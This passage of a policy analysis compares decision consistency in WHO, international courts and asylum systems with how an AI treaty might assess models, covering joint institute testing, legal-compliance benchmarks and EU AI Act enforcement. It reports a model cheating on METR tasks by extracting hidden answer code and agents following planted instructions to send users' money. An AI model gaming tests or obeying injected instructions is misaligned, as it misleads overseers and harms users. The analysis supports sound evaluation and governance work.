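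*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (PHEIC is WHO's acronym for these emergencies) extends the analysis to 101 statements on ten events up to November 2023 and also finds that committees applied the criteria inconsistently. The two studies differ on H1N1. Mullen and colleagues record that the committee considered the outbreak extraordinary, while the later study finds no explicit mention of this in the decision to declare. Mullen and colleagues accepted implied criteria, which may explain the difference. Coding the statements requires judgment, and in the later study one researcher coded them all, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed.

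Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the mpox committee in 2022 was the first to discuss all three criteria in substance. Outsiders can now check the reasoning more easily, but that doesn't prove decisions have become more consistent, since judges in the experiment on written reasons left out the facts that seem to have influenced them.

### A late declaration and a divided committee

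The Ebola outbreak in the Congo began in August 2018 and had reached Uganda by the committee's third meeting, in June 2019. The members called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged the risk to neighbouring countries and asked for more money, but they concluded it did not meet all three criteria. They had debated whether a declaration might have unintended consequences, and at an early meeting they had reasoned that formal recommendations would not improve the response.

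In July, doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of two million people. The committee then recommended a declaration, more than 11 months after the outbreak began. Members also wanted the world to "take notice". The treaty's criteria include neither the usefulness of a declaration nor the need for publicity.

The delay may still have been sensible, since a declaration might have led neighbouring governments to close their borders, making it harder to bring in doctors and supplies. But in that case the committee rejected the label because of its consequences, much as governments avoided the word "non-compliance" in nuclear cases. An AI council that feared a stock market crash could likewise conclude that an escaped agent had never been out of control.

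When a question is close, the advice also depends partly on who sits on the committee, as the mpox decision shows. In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring an emergency, and in July its members split nine to six against. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee. If 40% of all qualified experts agreed with the six, a new committee of fifteen chosen at random would have had a 21% chance of a majority in favour.

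A Director-General who stays for years may decide more consistently than committees that change with each disease, but any bias would then affect every case, as it would with a single appeal body. Mullen and colleagues instead propose standardising the definitions, requiring committees to list evidence for each criterion, and adding experts in global health law.

In 2024 WHO's member states amended the treaty to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can use it when a communicable disease meets a further set of standards: it has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial disruption, and requires faster and stronger international action. Tedros had asked for an intermediate level, because an all-or-nothing choice made decisions harder. The new level is above the old one, so it would not have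 helped with Ebola in June 2019, when the committee wanted something below a full emergency.

The amendments also make these decisions more consequential. Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) points out that the Director-General, advised by the committees, can recommend the worldwide use of particular health products, such as vaccines, that they consider necessary in an emergency.

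None of these figures include outbreaks that governments failed to report. A government must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of four questions, such as whether the event is unusual or its health effects are serious. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) recommends more prescriptive criteria and training for the officials who answer these questions. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a state's own officials decided which sandbox escapes were serious enough to report.

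### How judges vote when their own state is a party

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, used judges' votes, which are easier to count than their reasons, to test whether ICJ judges favour the states that appointed them. Fifteen judges normally sit, and a state without a judge of its nationality can appoint an *ad hoc* judge for its case. The draft version, *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (2004), covers 56 cases and about a hundred rounds of voting.

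Judges with a tie to one of the parties voted for that party about 90% of the time (143 of 160 votes). Other judges voted for a given party just under half of the time. Ad hoc judges, whom governments pick for a single dispute, supported the state that appointed them in 94 of 104 votes. Permanent judges, whom the UN elects, supported their home state almost as often, in 49 of 56 votes.

All the judges in a case hear the same arguments, so an uneven mix of cases cannot explain why they vote differently. Posner and de Figueiredo also used a regression that compared judges within the same case. Even so, the home-state votes don't prove that judges follow instructions. Judges may find their own country's legal arguments more natural because they trained in the same tradition. States may also settle the easy disputes, so that the Court hears those where the law is least clear and loyalties can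 most affect votes.

A judge's bias does not necessarily change the outcome. If each side has one loyal judge, their votes cancel out and the other thirteen judges decide. In the 21 rounds of voting that involved the United States, the American judge voted for the United States 17 times, but the Court found for it only 9 times, so the American judge was on the losing side at least 8 times.

The result is more vulnerable if judges from other states also favor one party. Suppose the two loyal judges cancel out and each of the other thirteen is equally likely to support either party. The applicant then wins half of the time. If three of the thirteen come from friendly states and each supports the applicant 80% of the time, it wins 70% of the time. But if the case is so clear that each of the other ten has only a 10% chance of supporting the applicant, it wins about 1% of the time, even if the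 three friendly judges always vote for it. Favoring one party matters most in close cases, as it did for the panels of assessors.

Posner and de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own. Their draft reports only weak evidence that regional and military alliances influence judges. A wealth bias would be awkward for an AI tribunal, which might often hear complaints by poor states against the rich states where developers work.

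A later study by Ma and Guo, *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, also found that judges favoured their home or appointing states in cases from 2005 to 2016. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, estimated each judge's position from votes up to January 2023, placing judges who often voted together close to one another. When they disagreed, the judges divided along lines similar to those between their home states in the UN General Assembly. Because this study uses only non-unanimous votes, it cannot show how often politics affects the Court's work as a whole, which includes unanimous decisions such as the one against Qatar's neighbours in 2020.

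### Strictness and loyalty in Strasbourg

In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), the political scientist Erik Voeten analysed dissents at the European Court of Human Rights and found no evidence that judges systematically favoured culturally or politically similar countries. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments. The clearest pattern was that some judges deferred to governments in general more than others did.

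That last difference still makes decisions inconsistent, because the same applicant could win before a strict panel and lose before a deferential one. But it does not favour one state over another, so a government that loses before a strict panel has less reason to think the same judges would have treated its rivals better. Good panel selection can also average out much of the difference.

In 2010 the court replaced renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term, so its judges no longer need their governments to nominate them again. In *Judicial independence and impartiality*, Molbæk-Steensig reports that judges then wrote more separate opinions criticising the states that had appointed them and fewer defending those states. This is good evidence that judges write more independently, but it does not show that more cases ended differently. Other changes at the court over the same years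 could also have contributed to this shift.

Home-state bias could do more harm in Strasbourg than at the ICJ, because the usual panel of seven includes a judge from the accused state, while most applicants are private individuals with no judge on their side to offset that vote. If the other six judges are each equally likely to vote either way and the national judge supports the government 90% of the time, the government wins about 63% of the time instead of 50%. The shipping company in state B would face the same imbalance if an AI tribunal let it sue state A directly and gave A a seat on the panel. A treaty could exclude judges of A's nationality or let the company choose a judge too.

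### One asylum test, many governments

European asylum law may be the closest precedent for an AI treaty that states apply themselves. Under a common EU test, member states must protect people who have a well-founded fear of persecution or face a real risk of serious harm at home. National officials decide the claims, and the *recognition rate* is the share of decisions that grant protection.

Asylum recognition rates have differed widely between countries, even for applicants of the same nationality. In 2016 Italy granted protection to more than 90% of Afghan applicants at first instance, while Bulgaria granted it to fewer than 5%.

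However, nationality is only a rough guide to the strength of a claim. Suppose that every state approves 90% of strong claims and 10% of weak ones. A state where 80% of claims are strong would then have a recognition rate of 74%, and a state where 20% are strong would have a rate of 26%. The rates differ by 48 points even though officials in both states treat like cases alike.

Such differences can arise for ordinary reasons. Members of a persecuted minority may join relatives in one country, while young men from a safer region go to another. Applicants with a good lawyer can present better evidence. Some applicants may leave a country before their interview, and the approval rate depends on how officials count them. If 30 of 100 applicants leave and 35 of the others receive protection, the rate is 50% if officials exclude those who left and 35% if they record them as refusals.

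There is a limit to how large a gap the mix of cases can explain. In the example, it could produce a gap of at most 80 points, and only if every strong claim went to one state and every weak claim to the other. The gap between Italy and Bulgaria was larger. The mix could explain all of it only if almost all Afghans in Italy had overwhelming claims and almost all those in Bulgaria had hopeless ones, which is hard to believe. A smaller gap, such as the one between 55% and 70%, is much more ambiguous because it could come from the applicants, the officials or the counting rules, and nationality figures alone cannot separate them.

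### Officials in the same building

The United States provides a cleaner test of consistency because many officials there apply the same law in one place. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) analysed four levels of the US asylum system.

| Level | Decisions | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 884 asylum officers | 133,000, on applicants from eleven countries | Seven years |
| 225 immigration judges | 140,000 | Four and a half years |
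| Board of Immigration Appeals | 126,000 | Six years |
| Federal courts of appeals | 4,215 | 2004 and 2005 |

In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The method Fischman used for the Supreme Court implies that these two judges would disagree in 83% to 93% of cases if they heard the same ones.

That calculation requires each judge to receive a similar mix of cases. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, an American research centre that analyses government records, compares random assignment to a drug trial. In a trial, chance decides which treatment each patient receives, so large groups should be alike at the start. If a court assigns cases at random, judges with many cases should receive equally strong ones, and a lasting gap between their decisions must come from something other than the cases, such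 as the judges' own inclinations.

Chance can still produce gaps when judges have few cases. If two judges would each approve 40% of claims in the long run, either could easily approve between 26% and 54% in a set of 50 cases. With 500 cases, the likely range narrows to between 36% and 44%. Both ranges are far from 5% and 88%. Non-random assignment of cases is a more serious concern. If one judge hears mainly detained applicants, for example, that judge's approval rate can't be fairly compared with the others'.

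Even random assignment doesn't permit comparisons between cities. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* warns against comparing judges on different courts, because applicants' nationalities and access to lawyers vary. It reports that judges denied 91% of applicants who had no lawyer. Some of that figure may reflect lawyers choosing strong cases rather than their skill.

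*Refugee Roulette* also links an asylum seeker's chance of success to the judge's gender and earlier career, neither of which makes the claim stronger or weaker. Schoenholtz and colleagues nevertheless reject quotas, which could make two judges' approval rates equal without making them approve the same people. They recommend better training and more independent appeals instead.

Stephen Legomsky, an immigration lawyer whom the *Stanford Law Review* asked to respond, warned against drastic remedies and argued that some inconsistency may have to remain, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. That position is reasonable if the only remedy is political pressure on judges, but it is harder to accept when an applicant's prospects depend on which of two courtrooms a clerk selects. Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* places the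 gaps in asylum decisions within a long record of similar disparities in American agencies.

### Counting decisions about AI

These studies show that officials with discretion can reach very different decisions under the same text. They do not show how much of the difference discretion causes, because none of them has one group decide cases under a precise rule and another decide the same cases under a loose standard. They also measure agreement rather than accuracy, so the Miami figures alone do not show whether the judge at 5% or the one at 88% was closer to the law.

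The size of the gaps in asylum decisions can't be applied to AI either. An asylum judge often has to decide whether to believe an applicant's account of events in another country. An AI inspector may have server logs and a copy of the agent to test, so inspectors might agree far more often on what happened in the break-in. They could still disagree about whether it amounted to "loss of human control", and asylum figures can't be used to predict how often.

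A new AI body would also have too few decisions for this kind of analysis. If one panel tended to find violations in 60% of cases and another in 40%, researchers would need about 97 randomly assigned cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the two panels together decided ten cases a year, this would take more than nineteen years, and the agents in the last cases would have little in common with those in the first.

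The body could learn much sooner whether two panels decide consistently by giving both the same files. If they disagreed on 12 of 40, the estimated disagreement rate would be 30%, with a margin of roughly 14 points either way, and differences in the mix of cases could not explain the disagreement.

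## Experiments on assessors and AI tests

Government institutes in different countries have each run the same tests on one AI model, and legal experts have each rated the same documents against the EU's AI Act. Neither group had an obvious reason to favour one answer, so their disagreements probably came from differences in method and judgement rather than loyalty.

### Three institutes test one model

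In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model answered 89.9% of questions correctly in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States', according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). All three teams asked the model to reason step by step and gave it eight worked examples, which were the same in the Singaporean and American tests.

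The teams shared their code and logs and found that their scores differed because they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and their software extracted the final answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If a treaty had prohibited models that score above 92%, Llama would at first have been lawful in Singapore and unlawful in the other two countries. With a limit of 95%, the countries would have reached different verdicts even after the correction.

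The teams also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the text doesn't answer some of the questions. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two had kept theirs basic. These were differences in method, and this time there was no fault to correct. A treaty would have to specify whether its limit applies to a model's ordinary performance or to the best performance a skilled tester can get. For a limit on hacking ability, the best performance is more relevant, because a criminal would also improve the instructions.

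These experts met every week and opened their files to each other. The institutes of states A and B might be less willing to do so after the break-in.

### Agents in nine languages

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the network's second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the third exercise tested agents and that the network published its results in July 2025.

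The full results are in a report by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In one half of the exercise, two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some requests were harmful, such as one for a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Human annotators read a record of the agent's actions and marked it as a pass or a fail. One agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%.

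The pass rates reflect more than safety, because on some innocent tasks an agent also failed if it refused outright or could not operate its tools. In Farsi, the agents sometimes agreed to harmful tasks but could not finish them, which limited the harm. The Canadian team that studied those results expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same record. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some chose pass or fail even in doubtful cases, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess.

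Two language models also judged the records. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans, but they were stricter in Mandarin. In one common dispute, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. Humans failed it for complying in part, while some of the models passed it because it had not completed the harmful act. In criminal law, this is the problem of attempts, and a treaty could settle it by stating whether an attempt crosses the threshold.

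In the other half of the exercise, British, Australian and EU testers tried two more models, E and F, on hacking puzzles and varied the test settings.

| What the testers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Model E solved about 68% of one set and 11% of the other |
| Temperature (how random the model's answers are), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's score fell by about 39% on the easier set; Model F's changed little |
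| Instructions | No significant effect overall |
| Removal of one tool | No significant effect overall, but the models used far more computation |
| Twice as much text per attempt | Almost no additional successes |

In their closing summary, Seah and colleagues identify Model F as the model that was sensitive to temperature, which contradicts their detailed results and is apparently a mistake.

Each model attempted every puzzle ten times. In the easier set, Model E had mixed results on 49% of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Model F had mixed results on 57%. A treaty that prohibits an agent that "can" break into a network would have to specify how often the agent must succeed. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would usually fail a single test but would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time.

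The test environment was also faulty. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could have solved many of the affected puzzles another way, so these figures don't measure how much the faults lowered the scores. Under a legal limit on capability, such faults would favour the developer, who would have little reason to report them.

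### What the network does now

Members of the network met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network has ten members, including the United States and the EU but not China. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* names Britain as its coordinator for 2026.

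The members met again in Seoul in July 2026. By then they had completed their first guidance for independent testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It recommends that testers always score different models by the same criteria, but allows them to give each model different instructions to measure its best performance. It also recommends that they record every change and keep the questions for the final score separate from those used to improve the instructions. Otherwise, a tester could keep adjusting the instructions until they suited those particular questions.

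The guidance does not cover tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. State B could use it to challenge a badly run test, but not to show that State A's agent had crossed a threshold. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have already followed up the third exercise with a smaller joint evaluation of agents that expose private data during routine use.

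### Legal experts judge the same documents

Someone still has to compare a test score with a legal text, and legal experts can disagree at that stage too. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Almost no real compliance documents are public, so they had a language model write 120 extracts about fictional systems and told it to make about a third of the systems compliant and the rest non-compliant. Six people, all lawyers, law graduates or law students, then rated the extracts, with three people reading each one. They rated the probability that the system complied with a particular article of the Act from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

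Marino and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement among people who rated the same extract, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled randomly among the extracts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' alpha was 0.651, so their disagreement was about 35% of the chance level. If the calculation used squared differences, which is common for such scales, the published distribution of scores implies a typical gap of about 1.2 points between two experts on the same extract. Marino and colleagues call this level of agreement moderate, but too low for strong conclusions.

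Much of the disagreement came from two experts with opposite biases. One scored 0.917 points too low on average and the other 0.6 too high, so their scores would typically differ by about 1.5 points. Excluding both raises alpha to 0.786. Their biases resemble the national leans in the theoretical model of assessors, except that nobody had chosen these experts to represent a side. An AI body could use shared practice files to identify assessors with such biases before they hear real cases, then retrain them or place them on mixed panels.

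The three experts disagreed most about whether a credit-scoring system met the rules on risk management. Two gave the extract a 5 and the third gave it a 1. A panel deciding by majority would have approved the system, but a single assessor picked at random from the three would have had a one-in-three chance of rejecting it.

Experts might agree more now than they did in this study. In September 2025 no court had interpreted the Act and its technical standards were unfinished, so the experts had little guidance. But they read only short extracts, and a real dispute might produce more disagreement. Assessors would also have to decide whether to believe the documents, and each side's lawyers would offer them a different reading.

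### Language models as assessors

Marino and colleagues gave the same extracts to ten language models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts overall. It scored 113 of the 120 extracts within one point of the experts' median. Its agreement with the median was 0.863 on weighted kappa, another statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Gemini's 0.863 is higher than the experts' 0.651, but that doesn't mean Gemini was more consistent than they were. The two figures are different statistics, and the median of three ratings is easier to agree with than one person's rating because it removes much of the individual noise. Other models were lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored above the experts' median on 54% of the extracts and below it on only 2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank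 but its scores became less accurate on the other measures.

A treaty body could make its assessments more consistent by using one fixed model for every state. Every developer would then face the same errors, but some would be better at exploiting them. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documents to get a good result. If the model were public, a developer could write a hundred versions of its safety file, run the model on each and submit the one with the highest score.

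These models may also be better at handling legal documents than at judging danger. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of about 30 models on 600 chemistry questions that could have harmless or harmful purposes. The company Scale AI found that the models' severity ratings differed significantly from those of experts. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) cites evidence that models can invent legal claims and fail to correct false premises. If the developer's file stated that the shipping company had authorised the login, a model might accept this without proof.

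### Should cheating count?

In June 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time people would need for tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. A horizon of ten hours therefore doesn't mean that the AI works for ten hours.

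GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under an imagined limit of 40 hours |
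|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lawful |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Prohibited |
| Success | More than 270 hours | — | Prohibited |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its horizon is below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. If the assessor excludes the five cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. Two of the three methods therefore put the horizon above the 40-hour limit, although everyone agrees on what the model did.

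Each method has reasonable arguments for it. A model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work, which supports counting the attempt as a failure. But if the limit is meant to keep dangerous agents out of computer networks, finding a way into hidden files is part of the danger. Leaving out the attempts avoids the question, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

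Under a legal limit, METR's usual method would also give developers a reason not to correct cheating. A developer whose model had a time horizon close to 40 hours could leave the model's tendency to cheat in place, because each detected cheat would lower the measured horizon. A treaty could count cheating as failure when measuring capability and treat a high rate of cheating as a separate reason to restrict the model.

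Even with an agreed method, the treaty would need a standard of proof. When METR excluded attempts in which the model cheated, its estimate was 71 hours, but the confidence interval started at 13 hours. A body that acted on the best estimate would prohibit the model, while one that required 95% confidence would not. If the developer instead had to prove that its model was below the limit, even the result from METR's usual method would hardly be enough, because its interval extends to 40 hours.

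METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was a sensible use of incomplete evidence, but it required discretion that a numerical limit is supposed to remove. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information.

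### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A similar problem can arise without cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI has to work out without instructions. It is scored on how efficiently it uses its moves compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one version of the test software and 99.9% with another.

This software, called a *harness*, passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model has to write down any information it will need later. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Even on the setting with no extra reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with this harness, compared with 35.2% with the standard one.

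The dispute began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits commercially from a higher score, but it has a fair argument that its customers use these settings. ARC Prize wanted a simple test that treats all companies alike, and it now publishes both results.

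Under a legal limit on capability, the companies' incentives would probably reverse. If the limit were 80%, OpenAI would have good reason to prefer the standard harness, under which GPT-6 Astra would be lawful. An assessor could also choose a harness to help an ally. Comparisons can also go wrong by accident. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

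### Fixing the test method

A treaty could remove much of this discretion by specifying the test as precisely as the limit. An annex could name the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and the amount of computation. It could also state how to count cheating and whether the best estimate is enough for a finding. If the annex had adopted METR's usual method and the best estimate, every assessor with METR's data would have found GPT-5.6 Sol lawful under the 40-hour limit.

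Someone would still have to decide which attempts were cheating. METR's definition depends partly on what a task forbids, and METR thinks the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat. Disputes about whether a trick was allowed would therefore continue, at least until the body had built up precedents.

Identical settings can also affect models differently. If the annex set the temperature at 1.15 for every model, Model E from the hacking tests would score far below its best, while Model F would score about the same as usual. For a limit on dangerous capability, it would be fairer to give testers the same time and computation to find each model's best settings. But this brings back some discretion, since one team may be better at the search than another.

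An agent's result on a fixed test is also weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. Two laboratories could give A's agent the same score and both fail to predict the break-in. Agreement between evaluators who use different methods would be more reassuring. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on AI companies to admit several independent organisations and to let them publish where their conclusions differ.

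The method would also become outdated, as a limit on training computation would. Once most new models score close to 100%, the test can't distinguish between them. Developers can train on published tasks, which raises scores without a matching rise in ability. An old harness may lack features that newer models rely on, and a computation budget that was generous for one generation may be too small for the next, so a dangerous model could pass as harmless. The body could keep the test useful for longer by keeping some tasks secret, but the developer would then have to trust tasks it couldn't inspect.

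Eventually the body would have to replace the test and convert the limit to the new scale. It could run both versions on the same models for a while and compare the scores, but there may be no single conversion rate. When ARC Prize changed the harness and kept the reasoning setting the same, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, a factor of about 1.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by a factor of 2.9 in OpenAI's comparison, which used a different set of games. A limit of 30% on the old harness would become about 47% at Astra's rate and 86% at Sol's. The factors differ partly because no score can exceed 100%. A formula that allowed for this would still be wrong for some models if models gain different amounts from the new harness. Some models would become unlawful on the day the test changed, even though the models themselves had not, and the treaty would need to give their developers time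 to respond.

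## The European Union's system in operation

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has an office that can test a company's AI model and decide whether the company has broken the law. The EU's AI Act covers AI that companies sell or use in the 27 member states, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models. The Commission is the closest working example of a body above states that makes legal decisions about AI.

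The Act places its duties on companies, so nobody has to attribute a company's conduct to a state. If the developer in state A sells its model in the EU, the Commission can investigate the developer even if A's government knew nothing about the test. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises *general-purpose models* (the versatile models behind chatbots and agents), while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The AI Office also supervises systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

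### Above and below 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it classifies models with such capabilities as carrying *systemic risk*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The developer of a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have none of these duties, because the model isn't general-purpose.

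The Commission's 2025 guidelines let a developer choose its own method of estimating the total FLOP, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

A developer above the limit can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission rejects arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", a standard with no numerical threshold. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms, allows similar rebuttals. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways between businesses and customers, although all three exceeded the law's size limits. It rejected ByteDance's arguments about TikTok. ByteDance sued, and the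 EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in July 2024.

The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as carrying systemic risk. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its test results and the number of its users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The annex does not otherwise weight the criteria, so two officials could reach opposite conclusions about a model that is very good at hacking but has few customers. The agent from state A that took 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would escape the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it. Its developer could ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

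A scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with at most three from any one country. The panel can only advise. Its members serve renewable two-year terms, so a member who wants to stay has some reason not to embarrass the Commission. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no formal alert.

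### Tests, orders and fines

If a developer's documents don't resolve the question, the AI Office can test the model through the interface customers use or with deeper access, including to source code. It can appoint outside experts to help. This is the most technical stage, but the office still has discretion in choosing how to test.

Access to models may be a bigger problem than testing methods. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP article in The New Indian Express, reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission's legal power to demand a model is therefore less useful when another government can stop the developer from handing it over.

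If an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale or withdraw the model from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. Instead of imposing a measure, the Commission can accept a developer's promises and make them binding. That would probably be quicker, but it could leave no clear decision on whether the developer had crossed a threshold, which would give other developers little guidance.

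The Commission is hard to classify. Governments nominate its members, one from each state, but may not instruct them, so it is not a political body like the nuclear agency's Board. It is not a court either, because it both opens the case and imposes the penalty. Before fining a company, it must tell the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

### What the judges can review

A company can ask the General Court to annul the Commission's decision and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase fines. On complex technical questions, EU courts usually check whether the facts are accurate and support the conclusion, without redoing the whole assessment. If the AI Office found that an agent could break into defended networks, the judges would probably examine how the office tested the agent rather than repeat the test.

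Even a numerical threshold can lead to years of litigation. Under the Digital Services Act, another EU platform law, an online service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has extra duties. The Commission applied these duties to the fashion retailer Zalando in April 2023 after counting 83 million users. Zalando argued that only about 31 million had seen goods from outside sellers, the part of its business that the law covered. In September 2025, 28 months after the Commission's decision, the General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own goods.

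Some cases take much longer. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the courts only finally settled in 2024 that the fine was invalid. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the Commission's order, so a developer might have to withdraw a model long before it learns whether the order was lawful. The developer can ask a judge for a temporary suspension, but must show that the matter is urgent.

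### When one country bans a system and another objects

National authorities enforce the Act's prohibitions on particular practices, such as manipulative AI that causes significant harm. They will also enforce the rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Most will apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

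If the French authority, for example, concludes that an AI system breaks the rules, it gives the company up to 15 working days under Article 79 to correct the fault or withdraw the system. If the company does neither, the authority can ban the system in France at once, and it must notify the Commission and the other states. Under Article 81, *Union safeguard procedure*, the other authorities then have three months to object, or 30 days for a prohibited practice.

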